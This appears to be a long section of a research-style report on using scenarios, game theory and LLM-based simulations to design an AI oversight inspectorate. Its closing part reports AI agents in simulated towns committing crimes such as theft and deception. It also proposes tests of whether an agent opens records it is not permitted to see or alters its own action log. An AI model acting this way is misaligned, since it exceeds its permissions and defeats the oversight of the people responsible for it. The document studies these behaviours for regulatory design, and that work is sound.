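Even a moderate error in timing matters for the inspectorate. An event that AI 2027 set 21 months after publication, in January 2027, would arrive in March 2027 if events moved at 90 percent of the scenario's pace and in December 2027 at 65 percent. An inspectorate that opens in mid-2027 would have time to prepare at the slower pace but would be too late at the faster one.

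The claims about politics have been less accurate than those about technology. The authors consider the section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, very accurate. The section on mid-2026 predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and make computing power a top priority, and as far as they can tell this hasn't happened. Its description of Chinese technology was fairly accurate. It put the best Chinese models about six months behind, and one index suggests the gap is about four months. The authors' largest error was about how important the public considers AI, although they suspect they chose a poor survey to measure it.

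Two wrong political forecasts are too few to prove a general rule, but the difference may arise because test scores and revenue follow trends that a forecaster can extend, whereas a government can do nothing for years and then change course in a week. In Green's experiments, experts who had only read about a conflict were hardly better than chance at predicting the decision that ended it. A scenario is therefore more reliable about what AI will be able to do when the inspectorate opens than about whether ministers will support it.

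### Why detail persuades

Every detail a writer adds makes a scenario less likely to come true exactly as written, yet it often makes readers believe it more. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated this with professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it requires both the break and an invasion. But the second group's average estimate was 0.47 percent, compared with 0.14 percent for the first group.

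Philip Tetlock found a related problem in exercises meant to open people's minds. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking specialists on Canada and Japan to work through detailed scenarios leading to different outcomes. Afterwards they gave many of the outcomes higher probabilities, and their totals for mutually exclusive outcomes came to well over 100 percent. Specialists who normally considered many points of view, and who had been the better forecasters, were more affected than those who relied on one big idea.

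These findings are a reason not to take probabilities from a story, or from people who have just spent a year writing one. The AI Futures Project warns of the same effect. It also warns that writers can grow more confident while staying confused about the parts they skipped, and that a story doesn't show which details matter or how sure its author is of each one.

One remedy is to list the steps the story needs and estimate the probability of each separately. Suppose the inspectorate's success story requires the developer to notice an incident, recognise it as serious, report it within 72 hours, give the inspectors enough information to understand it, and obey their order. If each step has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has only a 33 percent chance. Because no single step looks weak, a reader could easily expect the story to end well.

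### Thousands of futures

In robust decision making, analysts use a computer to run a plan through hundreds or thousands of futures instead of relying on a single story. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) of RAND set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts vary everything they are unsure of, without trying to say which future is likely. They then mark the futures in which the plan fails and look for a simple description of what those futures have in common.

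Lempert and Groves (2010), in *Identifying and evaluating robust adaptive policy responses to climate change for water management agencies in the American west*, tested a Southern California water agency's long-term plan. The plan did badly mainly when less rain fell, less of it soaked into the groundwater, and climate change reduced the region's imported water, all at the same time. The agency could watch for these conditions and delay some expensive measures until they began to appear.

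A small version for the inspectorate needs only arithmetic. Suppose 15 of the 40 staff handle incident reports and each works 20 days a month, which gives 300 working days a month. Their monthly workload is the number of developers, times the reports each developer sends in a month, times the working days each report takes. The drafters might try 10, 20 or 40 developers; one, five or ten reports a month from each; and one, two or four days per report, which makes 27 possible futures.

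The team falls behind in nine of the futures. Seven of those nine have at least 20 developers, at least five reports from each and at least two days of work per report, and the team keeps up in only one other future that fits this description. The drafters can now watch for these conditions and compare remedies. Doubling the team to 30 people would reduce the failures to four. Letting developers combine minor incidents, so that none sends more than five reports a month, would reduce them only to six.

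Nine failures in 27 futures doesn't mean the design has a one in three chance of failing, because nobody knows whether the futures are equally likely. The ranges are also guesses, and fast AI progress could make them obsolete. If cheap open models let 400 companies operate at the level of today's ten, reports would overwhelm the team even if each company sent only one a month and each report took one day.

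The calculation also does not account for the fact that developers partly choose how many reports to send. If developers learned to hide their incidents, they would send fewer reports, and the calculation would count this as a future in which 15 people were enough.

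## Can a computer model predict how an oversight body will behave?

Game theory can model the developers' choices, which the workload calculation left out. The simplest model is the inspection game, in which an inspector checks that another party follows legal rules (Avenhaus, 2004, *Applications of Inspection Games*). The inspector wants to deter violations and to detect any that occur as quickly and reliably as possible.

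Suppose a developer gains *g* by breaking one of the inspectorate's rules, for example by training a model without waiting for a licence. Inspectors examine a share *r* of such cases, an inspection finds an existing violation with probability *d*, and the fine is *F*. A developer that breaks the rule expects to pay *r* × *d* × *F*. Breaking it doesn't pay if this is at least as large as *g*, so the inspection rate has to be at least

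*r* = *g* / (*d* × *F*).

With a fine of $500 million, a gain of $50 million and inspections that never miss a violation, inspectors need to examine 10 percent of cases to deter a violation. If they find only 40 percent of the violations in the cases they examine, they need to examine 25 percent. If they still find 40 percent but the gain is $500 million, the formula gives 250 percent, so even inspecting every case would not deter the developer. The table gives the required rate for a few other combinations.

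| Gain from the violation | Inspections find every violation | Inspections find 40% | Inspections find 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 10% | 25% | 100% |
| $100 million | 20% | 50% | No rate is enough |
| $500 million | 100% | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |

The drafters control only *F*. They don't yet know *d*, and developers have good reasons to keep *g* secret. The formula also omits a developer's losses other than the fine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a loss *L* to the penalty. If a discovered violation also cost the developer $1.5 billion in lost customers, and inspections found 40 percent of violations, inspecting 62.5 percent of cases would deter even the $500 million gain.

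The same work calculates how likely repeated audits are to catch a particular deficiency. If an auditor checks eight of a company's 20 controls each year and notices 80 percent of the deficiencies in those eight, the chance is 32 percent in one year and 69 percent over three. The work concludes that better or better-targeted checks help more than extra auditors. The formula alone doesn't show this, because doubling the number of checks raises the chance of detection as much as doubling their accuracy, so the better choice depends on which is cheaper. The three-year figure also assumes that the deficiency is still there in the third year, but an AI developer may have replaced the whole model by then.

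### When inspectors respond to incentives too

In the full game, the inspectorate also chooses how often to inspect. If every developer complies, inspections find nothing and waste money. But if the inspectorate therefore stops inspecting, developers again benefit from violations. In equilibrium, each side chooses its actions at random, with probabilities that give the other no reason to change.

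Suppose an inspection costs $1 million and finds 40 percent of violations, and the inspectorate values catching a violation at $25 million. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if more than 10 percent of cases are violations. If developers gain $50 million by breaking the rule and are fined $500 million when caught, then in equilibrium inspectors examine 25 percent of cases and developers break the rule in 10 percent. Doubling the fine cuts the inspection rate to 12.5 percent but leaves the violation rate at 10 percent, because the violation rate depends only on the cost of an inspection, its chance of finding a violation, and the value the inspectorate places on catching one.

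Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives it for a game between a solver and an auditor, and notes that researchers have debated whether it holds in repeated games or games with more players. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) reports that many field studies did not find less crime where punishment was higher, and says the paradox could explain this.

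Other evidence suggests the opposite. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) discuss why many firms obey regulations even though the expected penalty is low. One explanation is that agencies inspect firms with bad records more often, so a firm that commits a violation faces more inspections later as well as this year's fine. If so, the formula overstates how many inspections the inspectorate needs.

Even if the paradox is only partly true, it helps the drafters foresee that a finance ministry could treat a large fine as a reason to pay for fewer inspections. They can guard against this by writing a minimum inspection rate into the law.

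### Many developers and a limited budget

An agent-based model can give each developer its own gain, let developers copy each other or lobby, and limit the inspectorate's staff. These additions can change the result completely.

Suppose nine of the ten developers would gain between $6 million and $46 million from a violation, in steps of $5 million, and the tenth would gain $55 million. Inspectors examine 25 percent of cases and find 40 percent of violations, so the expected fine is $50 million. Each open case ties up enough staff to lower the inspection rate by five percentage points.

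At first, only the tenth developer breaks the rule. If inspectors catch it, the case lowers the inspection rate to 20 percent and the expected fine to $40 million, which makes violations profitable for two more developers. If inspectors catch them too, the rate falls to 10 percent and the expected fine to $20 million, and four more developers break the rule, bringing the total to seven of the ten. If the tenth developer's gain had been $49 million, no developer would have broken the rule. Lobbying that cut the inspectorate's budget could also start the same series of violations.

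In a real agent-based model, inspectors would catch violators at random. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated 80 firms over 240 periods. The firms chose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. They learned by trial and error which strategies paid, and copied profitable competitors. The paper compared a vague rule with a precise one that computers can check.

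Under the precise rule, 41 percent of firms stayed just inside the legal limit, compared with 37 percent before, and an index of consumer harm rose from 0.175 to 0.202. Updating the rule whenever harm rose helped only slightly. Another version of the model randomised the audits and let the regulator intervene when a firm appeared to cause harm, even if the firm had stayed within the limit. This lowered the index to 0.177 without more audits, and most of the improvement came from the power to intervene.

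The inspectorate's licensing threshold is a precise rule, so a developer can calculate its computing power and stop just below the limit. The simulation is a reason to let inspectors also act on harm below the threshold. But the vague rule did about as well as the improved precise one, and this power works only if inspectors can see the harm. The simulation also uses invented costs and benefits, and its results are not presented as estimates of how real firms behave.

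Running a model many times shows how much its results vary by chance, but it doesn't correct the model's assumptions. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025), for example, simulates the market for language models under five policies, including subsidies for open models and a 35 percent limit on market share. It runs each policy 100 times with 2,000 simulated users. A wrong assumption about those users would affect every run.

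### Evolutionary models of AI races and regulators

Some AI-specific models use evolutionary game theory. Simulated players copy others who are doing better and occasionally try something at random, instead of calculating the best move. The modeller works out which behaviour spreads.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race to dominate an area of AI. Safe developers pay for precautions and advance one step per round. Unsafe developers advance *s* times as fast, but with probability *q* they suffer a setback that destroys everything they have earned. They may also be found out, in which case they lose that round's earnings. A developer can be safe in every round, be unsafe in every round, or start safe and then copy its opponent's last move.

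When the prize is close and very large, two conditions determine the outcome. If all developers are unsafe, they reach the prize *s* times as fast but keep it only with probability 1 − *q*. As a group, they therefore do better by being safe if *s*(1 − *q*) is less than 1, that is, if *q* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.

Each developer has a stronger temptation to be unsafe, because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one. Against an opponent equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe developer gets either half the prize or nothing, a quarter on average, while an unsafe one gets either all of it or half, three quarters on average. Safety therefore spreads only if 3*s*(1 − *q*) is less than 1, which means *q* must be greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

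If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety even without a regulator. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all be better off developing safely but don't, so regulation helps. Below 33 percent, Han and colleagues conclude that regulation could do harm by slowing useful innovation.

This last conclusion depends on measuring welfare as the average payoff of the developers in the race, and few ministers would accept a 30 percent risk of a disaster that also hurt the public. The formulas apply only to short races, and in longer ones the chance of exposure matters more. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that existing models mostly assume a winner-take-all arms race, although laboratories can also share safety tests or profits.

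People don't behave quite as the model assumes either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a similar race in pairs. Unsafe choices moved a player forward 1.5 times as fast as safe ones but raised the risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The 60 and 90 percent groups fall on opposite sides of the 2019 formula's 78 percent boundary, so they should have behaved very differently, but they made unsafe choices about equally often.

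The experiment's payoffs and length differed from the formula's assumptions, so it doesn't refute the formula outright. But the researchers had also preregistered their own prediction of a difference, and it failed. Further analysis suggested that players became less safe after an opponent's unsafe move or when they were falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han then added a strategy that earlier models often omit, in which a player starts unsafe and then copies the opponent. The new model reproduced the general pattern, but because they chose the strategy after seeing the data, only a new experiment could show whether the model predicts behaviour.

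*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models how users decide whether to trust an AI product, developers whether to follow the rules, and regulators whether to enforce them. In the basic version, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether they enforce the rules or not. Because enforcement costs money, regulators that do nothing always end up with more than those that enforce, and the others copy them. Larger fines for developers don't change this.

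Rewarding regulators for catching unsafe developers helps, but it can produce a cycle. Enforcement makes developers comply, which leaves nobody to catch, so regulators stop enforcing and unsafe development returns. A more stable solution is for users to trust AI only when its regulator has a good reputation. In the simulations, this works when enforcement costs 0.5 and a trusted regulator receives 4, but not when enforcement costs 5. These results follow almost directly from the payoffs, since a regulator that spends 5 to receive 4 ends up with a net loss even if everyone trusts it.

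The model fits competing private auditors better than a single public inspectorate, which has no rivals to copy. Users may also be less attentive than the model assumes. *Trust or Check?* (2026) notes that earlier models treated trust as a single decision, and instead defines it as checking a product less often over time. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play the same game, and the effect of conditional trust depended on which language model they used.

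Even so, the basic version is useful because it prompts the drafters to ask what the inspectorate would lose by doing nothing. It may lose very little if its budget is fixed and nobody publishes its inspection rate.

### Share prices and pollution permits

Models have a better record in markets with detailed data. In the late 1990s, the American stock exchange Nasdaq was preparing to quote prices in cents instead of sixteenths of a dollar. The company BiosGroup built an agent-based model of the dealers and investors trading a single stock and, according to CIO Insight's *Case Study*, ran it over nearly three years. Nasdaq supplied records that identified the dealer behind each trade, so the modellers could base the simulated dealers on real ones.

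Outkin's *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (2012) lists six predictions made before Nasdaq began moving to smaller price steps in March 2001. For example, smaller steps would make it harder for the market to find the right price and would help "parasitic" traders who profit by stepping in just ahead of other people's orders. Outkin reports that the available studies supported most of the predictions. Nasdaq's own study found that stepping ahead of customers' orders increased and that quotes clustered at certain prices.

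This is a success because the predictions were made in advance and some described how traders would adapt to a new rule. But Outkin helped build the model and also judged the results. Some predictions were almost certain to come true, such as that trading volume would rise, potentially by 15 to 600 percent. The modellers had already seen one predicted effect, a sudden shift in dealers' strategies, when Nasdaq reduced its price steps in 1997.

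Economists have tested auctions of pollution permits with paid participants instead of simulated ones. From 1993, the US Environmental Protection Agency held yearly auctions of permits to emit sulphur dioxide. The seller who asked the lowest price received the highest bid, which gave sellers a reason to ask for less than their permits were worth. In the laboratory, Cason and Plott (*EPA's New Emissions Trading Mechanism*, 1996) compared these rules with an auction in which everyone trades at one price. The single-price auction was more efficient and gave more accurate information about what permits were worth.

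The flaw mattered much less in practice. Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey (1998), in *The Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions*, found that a fairly efficient private market had developed by mid-1994 and that the official auction was only a small part of the market. The experiment had tested the auction's rules but could not show how many companies would trade outside the auction.

Experiments had more influence on the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, in which north-eastern US states limit carbon dioxide from power plants. Holt, Shobe and colleagues (2007) tested several auction formats and recommended sealed bids, a single price and a minimum price. The states adopted all three and held their first auction in September 2008. From late 2010 to 2012, permits sold at the minimum price because power plants needed far fewer than the states offered. The minimum price proved valuable, but the experiments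 had not forecast demand for permits.

For the inspectorate, this suggests testing small, self-contained rules, such as one for choosing which developer to inspect next. Experimenters can compare two such rules in a laboratory because they set the payoffs, but they can't find out there whether developers will move their training abroad.

### The stress test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept passing

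A model can also fail after it becomes part of an oversight body's rules. In 1992, Congress created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy and guarantee American home loans. Congress told OFHEO to set the companies' capital requirements with a stress test. OFHEO took almost ten years to finish the rule, which took effect in 2002.

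The test was a statistical model rather than an agent-based one. It estimated how many borrowers would default or repay early from facts such as the age of the loan and its size relative to the house price. Each quarter, OFHEO applied the model to the companies' existing loans, assumed ten years of bad conditions, and calculated how much capital the companies needed to survive. Experts called the test state of the art. The economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded in a paper published by Fannie Mae that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero".

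Both companies' reported figures passed comfortably in all 24 quarters that the rule was in force, through June 2008. On 6 September 2008, the government declared the companies insolvent and took control of them, in a rescue that cost $187.5 billion.

*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) rebuilt part of the model that the regulator OFHEO used to stress-test Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. That part covered 30-year fixed-rate loans, about three-quarters of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated it from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. During the financial crisis, defaults were four to five times the forecast, even when the researchers gave the model the true path of house prices and interest rates.

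Borrowers' behaviour had changed. In the older data, a borrower whose loan exceeded 90 percent of the house price was about four times as likely to default as one who had borrowed less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008, the first borrower was 16 times as likely to default. Re-estimating the same model every quarter from the previous seven years of data would have roughly halved the forecast errors after 2006. Adding local unemployment and more detailed house prices would have reduced the errors further.

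The researchers then recalculated the capital requirement for these loans. The legal minimum was 0.45 percent of their value. Under OFHEO's original model, the requirement didn't rise above this minimum until the third quarter of 2008, when the companies were already failing. Under the re-estimated model, it would have risen above the minimum three quarters earlier. By the time of the rescue, the requirement was 0.51 percent under the original model, 1.7 percent under the re-estimated one and 3.7 percent under the extended one.

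The test had other problems besides old estimates. In OFHEO's bad scenario, house prices rose slightly for ten quarters before falling by a total of 11 percent, while real prices fell by 18 percent. The test also left out the companies' future loans, and more than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. Frame and colleagues criticise the assumption that prices would rise first, because new loans are most likely to default in their first few years. They do not blame OFHEO for failing to foresee the crash, which surprised almost everyone.

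The law made updates difficult by requiring OFHEO to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it, and to invite public comment on changes. OFHEO published every equation and parameter, so the companies knew which risks the test would miss. They also had political power, and spent $172.4 million on lobbying from 1998 to 2007. OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget each year. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, a provision in its initial 2005 budget withheld the money until its director was replaced.

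The researchers knew which loans had failed when they re-estimated the model, but they used only the original variables and data available at the time, so its earlier warning doesn't depend much on hindsight.

The inspectorate could repeat this failure if its law fixed a risk formula along with the licensing threshold. The newest loans in OFHEO's data were about five years old when its rule took effect. At the end of 2026, a model of AI developers with equally old data would rely on behaviour from before ChatGPT. But developers couldn't challenge mistakes in a secret formula. One compromise is to publish the method, require new estimates every year, and make the formula lapse if the inspectorate doesn't produce them.

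### What the inspectorate's drafters could measure

The Nasdaq model had a narrow rule to test, traders whose profits were measurable, and years of detailed records. OFHEO had even more past data, but that data stopped being a good guide to the future. The inspectorate has no records of its own, and the gains of the developers it inspects are private. New AI systems can also change both those gains and the ways of hiding a violation.

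Drafters can still measure some of the missing numbers. For example, they could ask a cooperative developer to hide ten violations in its files and have experienced auditors look for them. If the auditors found four, the best estimate of *d* would be 40 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 12 to 74 percent. For a gain of $50 million, the required inspection rate would then be between 14 and 82 percent. If the auditors found 40 of 100 hidden violations, the required rate would be between about 20 and 33 percent, as long as real developers hid their violations no better than the volunteer did.

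## Can language models stand in for regulators and firms?

In an agent-based model, the modeller has to write a rule for every choice a simulated developer can make. With a language model, the modeller can instead describe the developer's situation in ordinary words and ask what the developer does next. But somebody still has to check whether real developers behave the way the language model predicts.

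### Giving a language model a role

*Exploring the opportunities and challenges of using large language models* (Zeng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a land-use simulation in which a language model controls a meat tax. The researchers prompted the model to bring meat production to a target level. Before each decision, the model received a record of its past tax changes and how far production had missed the target. It then gave its reasoning and chose one of 11 tax changes, from a large cut to a large increase. Simulated land users responded, and their output was included in the next round's prompt.

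The same parts would work for a simulation of the invented inspectorate. The prompt tells a model to act as the developer's chief executive in the hospital incident used to test the 72-hour rule. Its memory holds the company's past dealings with inspectors. Each round is one day, in which the model may report the incident, keep investigating or say nothing. The modeller can also add politics. In *PoliticalSim* (2026), a simulated bill goes through a committee, briefings by interest groups, budget negotiations and offers of contributions to individual legislators before the final vote.

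The models running the meat tax did better than no policy, but worse than the best tax changes a search algorithm found. Agents that could learn from experience did best. Performance also depended on whether the model stated its reasoning before or after its decision, a technical choice by the modeller. These comparisons don't show whether a real ministry would have set similar taxes.

People can also influence these simulations while they run. During testing, a human operator read the model's proposals and could reject one with a comment, and the comment then became part of the agent's memory. This helps correct misunderstandings, but an operator who rejects whatever seems unrealistic will end up with a simulation that matches their own expectations.

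### Two models, opposite advice

Buscemi and colleagues had language models play Alalawi and colleagues' game among users, developers and regulators. Three copies of the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large, each took one role and received the payoffs in words and numbers. The copies could not communicate, and they played either one round or ten.

The table shows the most common result when the agents played once and users could make their trust depend on the regulator's reputation. "Works" means users trust, developers comply and regulators enforce. "Fails" means none of them do.

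| Cost of enforcement | Plain game theory | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Works | Works | Fails |
| 5 | Fails | Mostly works | Fails |

The language models' answers depended more on which company had made the model than on the cost of enforcement. At the higher cost, GPT-4o, playing the regulator, often chose options that lost money.

When the game ran for ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators cooperated less over time, which brought its results closer to the plain game. Mistral Large's agents cooperated less at first and then more. Buscemi and colleagues also gave agents personalities, such as a strict regulator or a cautious user, in the low-cost version, where theory predicts success. With these personalities, the two models mostly agreed on failure instead, so agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

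Buscemi and colleagues suggest that the models combine the payoffs with information from their training text about real regulators and users. If so, the models' departures from theory could improve the predictions. But the models may simply handle the payoffs badly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it includes no real regulators. If the inspectorate's drafters used the models to decide whether to publish its enforcement record, GPT-4o's results would support publication and Mistral Large's would count against it.

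### Simulated committees and real decisions

Central banks are convenient for testing such simulations. The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has eight scheduled meetings a year to decide whether to raise, hold or cut its interest rate, and its members explain their views in public.

*A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (Helm and Dassori, 2026) simulated 17 of the committee's 19 members using their speeches, testimony and other official records. Before each meeting, the simulated members received current economic figures and answered questions about monetary policy. The researchers scored how strongly the answers favoured higher or lower rates and used the average to predict the decision.

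The simulation correctly predicted 22 of the committee's 32 decisions from 2022 to 2025. Always predicting no change would have got 15 right, and repeating the previous decision would have got 25. Repeating the previous decision misses all seven changes of course, though, while the simulation caught two. The simulation never predicted a cut, although the committee made six. Simulating only the chair was as accurate as simulating all 17 members. For meetings after the language model's training data ended, the simulation did no better than always predicting no change.

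In *FedSight AI*, Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025) report a much higher figure. Their simulated committee debated and voted, and the best of three versions matched the real decision at 15 of 16 meetings in 2023 and 2024. But the agents could see the odds that financial markets gave to each decision shortly before the meeting, and the paper mainly compares the system with other models, not with a person who just reads those odds. The system also matched every decision in 2018, but GPT-4o, the model behind it, had almost certainly learned about those decisions in training.

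Legislatures provide many more votes to test models against. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) simulated 710 members in 47 important votes of 2024. Each prompt described a member's background, country and party, and included speeches from the debate with the speakers' names removed. The best model predicted a political group's majority position 86 percent of the time. On individual votes it scored 0.79, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for always guessing the most common vote. It was trained before the first of these votes, so it probably wasn't recalling them.

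This is a real but limited success. The model almost never predicted abstentions and did worst on parties at the political extremes. It also seems to have relied mainly on party membership. Replacing the speeches with ones that argued the opposite lowered the score in a simpler version of the test only from 0.77 to 0.75. An inspectorate that doesn't exist has no party line or voting record from which a model could predict its decisions.

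The test closest to AI governance is in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026). One task was to predict which of 99 AI bills would become law. Scores averaged the accuracy on bills that passed and on bills that failed, so guessing would score 50 percent. A language model that read the bill scored 80 percent, while a rule that looked only at whether the bill was in the US Congress scored 86 percent. Giving the model information about earlier events raised its score to 89 percent. A version that combined several agents reached 96 percent, but it used models whose training had ended after the decisions on 64 percent of the bills, so they may have already seen those outcomes.

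Le and colleagues also tested whether role-playing helps. They compared a single prompt asking a model how a policy would affect 34 kinds of organisation, such as chipmakers and AI laboratories, with a version in which a separate agent represented each kind. The single prompt did better with all three models. Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own hardly helped, and longer conversations didn't reliably help either. The answers they counted as correct came from another language model's reading of expert analyses, so this test is less solid than the one on bills.

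Green found the opposite with people, whose forecasts were about twice as accurate when they acted out a conflict as when they only read about it. One possible reason is that human players bring different knowledge and temperaments to a negotiation, while copies of one language model may have little new information to exchange.

Agents can still reach agreements in conversation, but the organisers' instructions or list of options may have caused them. In one experiment, agents adopted a proposed action 6 percent of the time when nobody mentioned it, 36 percent after another agent argued for it, and 41 percent when it was listed as an option without any argument. In a simulation of American export controls on semiconductors, none of 77 proposed coalitions linked American and Chinese organisations. When the instructions asked agents to include a partner from the other side, 37 of 72 did. If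 the inspectorate's drafters list "negotiate a settlement" as an allowed action, agents will probably settle more often because it is listed.

### Plausible behaviour and correct behaviour

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, argue that language models may make agent-based models even harder to validate. Critics had long complained that the agents in these models were too simple and that modellers rarely checked them against reality. Language models seem to fix the first problem by letting agents talk and make plans, but nobody can trace why a language model gave a particular answer, and its portrayals of people are often stereotypes. Le and colleagues, citing the review, report that 15 of 35 studies relied only on subjective judgements of whether the behaviour seemed plausible.

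*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a November 2025 wargame at George Mason University in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 military representatives from 12 NATO countries. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and released staged footage of the boarding. These moves divided the human players, with some wanting to keep up the pressure and others urging restraint.

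The players and four outside experts on Russia found this behaviour coherent and often recognisable, but too rational. The model never made a nuclear threat or reacted out of proportion. It also made factual errors, such as offering Poland better terms on Russian liquefied gas that Poland doesn't buy. The excessive caution may have come from the prompt, which penalised escalation. The organisers could make the model more volatile next time, but the experts' opinions would then shape the model as well as test it. No expert could say what Russia would have done, and Wolfe acknowledges that the model's accuracy is hard to validate. The game is better evidence that a language model can give officials a demanding opponent to practise against than that it can predict Russia's behaviour.

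Small changes in wording can affect the results more than the design under test. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a ten-round game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. They gave the players the same personality in different formats, such as a paragraph or a table. Changing the format shifted the rate of cooperation by up to 76 percentage points with one model, but by only one point with another. The inspectorate's drafters would have to test this for their own game, because they couldn't tell beforehand how sensitive their model was to such changes.

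Recall is harder to detect. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Luna was asked, without being given any data, how individual shares had moved during periods of 2022. It named the right direction 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. A model that remembers the movements of single shares will also remember what became of a well-known regulator. If the drafters backtest their simulation on OFHEO, the housing regulator whose stress test failed in 2008, the model will already have read about the failure many times. Green could disguise a dispute well enough that few people recognised it, but a language model may recognise one from a few details.

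The organisers' knowledge of later events can also influence a simulation. *Frontier Autolab* (2026) points out that whoever writes a briefing for a past date chooses what to mention, and that a judge who knows the outcome may mistake luck for foresight. The dates assigned to documents can also give a simulation information too early. The Federal Reserve publishes its meeting transcripts about five years after each meeting. When Helm and Dassori dated the transcripts by meeting instead of release, the simulated members could use text that was still secret, and accuracy rose from 69 to 75 percent.

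The safest test is therefore to have the model predict decisions made after its training ended, and to compare its predictions with those of a simple rule such as "the same as last time". Central banks will make enough decisions for this test within a few years. New AI regulators will take longer, and developers will have replaced the models by then.

### Thousands of runs

Defenders of these simulations can reply that a simulation doesn't need to predict the world to be useful. Games with human players are slow and expensive, and no two groups of players are alike, whereas a simulation can run thousands of times with a single rule changed.

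*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market of six AI developers, their funders, customers and a regulator. The regulator can't see how capable or safe the products are, so it relies on public scores, incidents and news coverage. The paper varies only whether the tests that rank the products are public or secret. In the simulation, secrecy brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on ten of 13 tests, as one would expect when developers can't prepare for the tests, but moved them further apart on the other three.

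The researchers present this as a hypothesis for others to check, not as a prediction about any real market. They also ran a version in which fixed rules replaced the language models, and the change went in the same direction for 12 of the 13 tests. This makes the result less likely to be a quirk of one model's wording, but it also suggests that the language models contributed little to it. Most of the effect came from the researchers' assumption about how secret tests would weight different skills. With a different set of starting tests, two of the three exceptions disappeared in the fixed-rule version.

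The inspectorate's drafters could test the 72-hour reporting rule the same way. A test with people would take about 84 games and 672 players. With language models, they could run 1,000 games with the rule and 1,000 without it. If the rule again raised the inspectors' success rate from 40 to 70 percent, the margin of error on the difference would be about four percentage points. But, as with any agent-based model, extra runs can't show whether a real chief executive would behave like the simulated one.

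A better design would divide the 2,000 games among four language models and five wordings of the prompts, with 50 games with the rule and 50 without it for each of the 20 combinations. If the rule helped in 19 combinations, the drafters could at least rule out that the result came from one model or one wording, but if it helped in only 11, they would have learned almost nothing from the simulation. Even 19 out of 20 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were trained on much of the same text and may share the same mistakes.

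This makes simulations most useful for deciding what to test on people. The drafters could simulate 30 versions of the reporting rule overnight, review the games in which a developer avoided reporting, and check whether the legal text allows what the developer did. If it does, the loophole is real, even if the simulated executive who found it behaved unrealistically. The drafters could then test the two or three most promising versions in games with groups of people.

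### When the regulated party is an AI agent

All these objections depend on the language model imitating a person. But some of the inspectorate's rules will apply to the behaviour of AI agents, such as the one that entered an Australian government health portal in June 2026. Inspectors can put a copy of such an agent in the simulation to find out how it behaves.

The company Emergence AI has tried something similar on a small scale. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the company built towns in which ten AI agents were supposed to live for 15 days, with more than 120 tools for communicating, voting and managing resources. Every town had the same laws against theft, deception and destroying property. Four towns each used a single model, and a fifth used a mixture.

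In the Claude Sonnet 4.6 town, the agents committed no crimes and all survived. The Gemini 3 Flash agents committed 683 crimes. The Grok 4.1 Fast agents committed 183 and were all dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes but lasted only seven days because they neglected their own survival.

Such large differences between models are a serious defect when the aim is to simulate people, but here they may be the finding, since an inspector would want to know that one company's agents break rules that another's obey. But Emergence AI ran each town only once, so some of the difference could be luck. The number of crimes also depends on the town's definition of crime and how scarce its resources are. Researchers would need to run each town many times to compare the models, and to compare laws they would need to change the laws while keeping the same model.

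The inspectorate could build a copy of a hospital's computer system with invented patients and give a developer's agent ordinary work in it. In half the runs, the agent would need a human's approval to open a new database. Inspectors could then count how often it opened records it had no permission to see or altered the log of its actions. This would test rules that act directly on the agent, but not the $500 million fine, which is meant to influence the company's executives.

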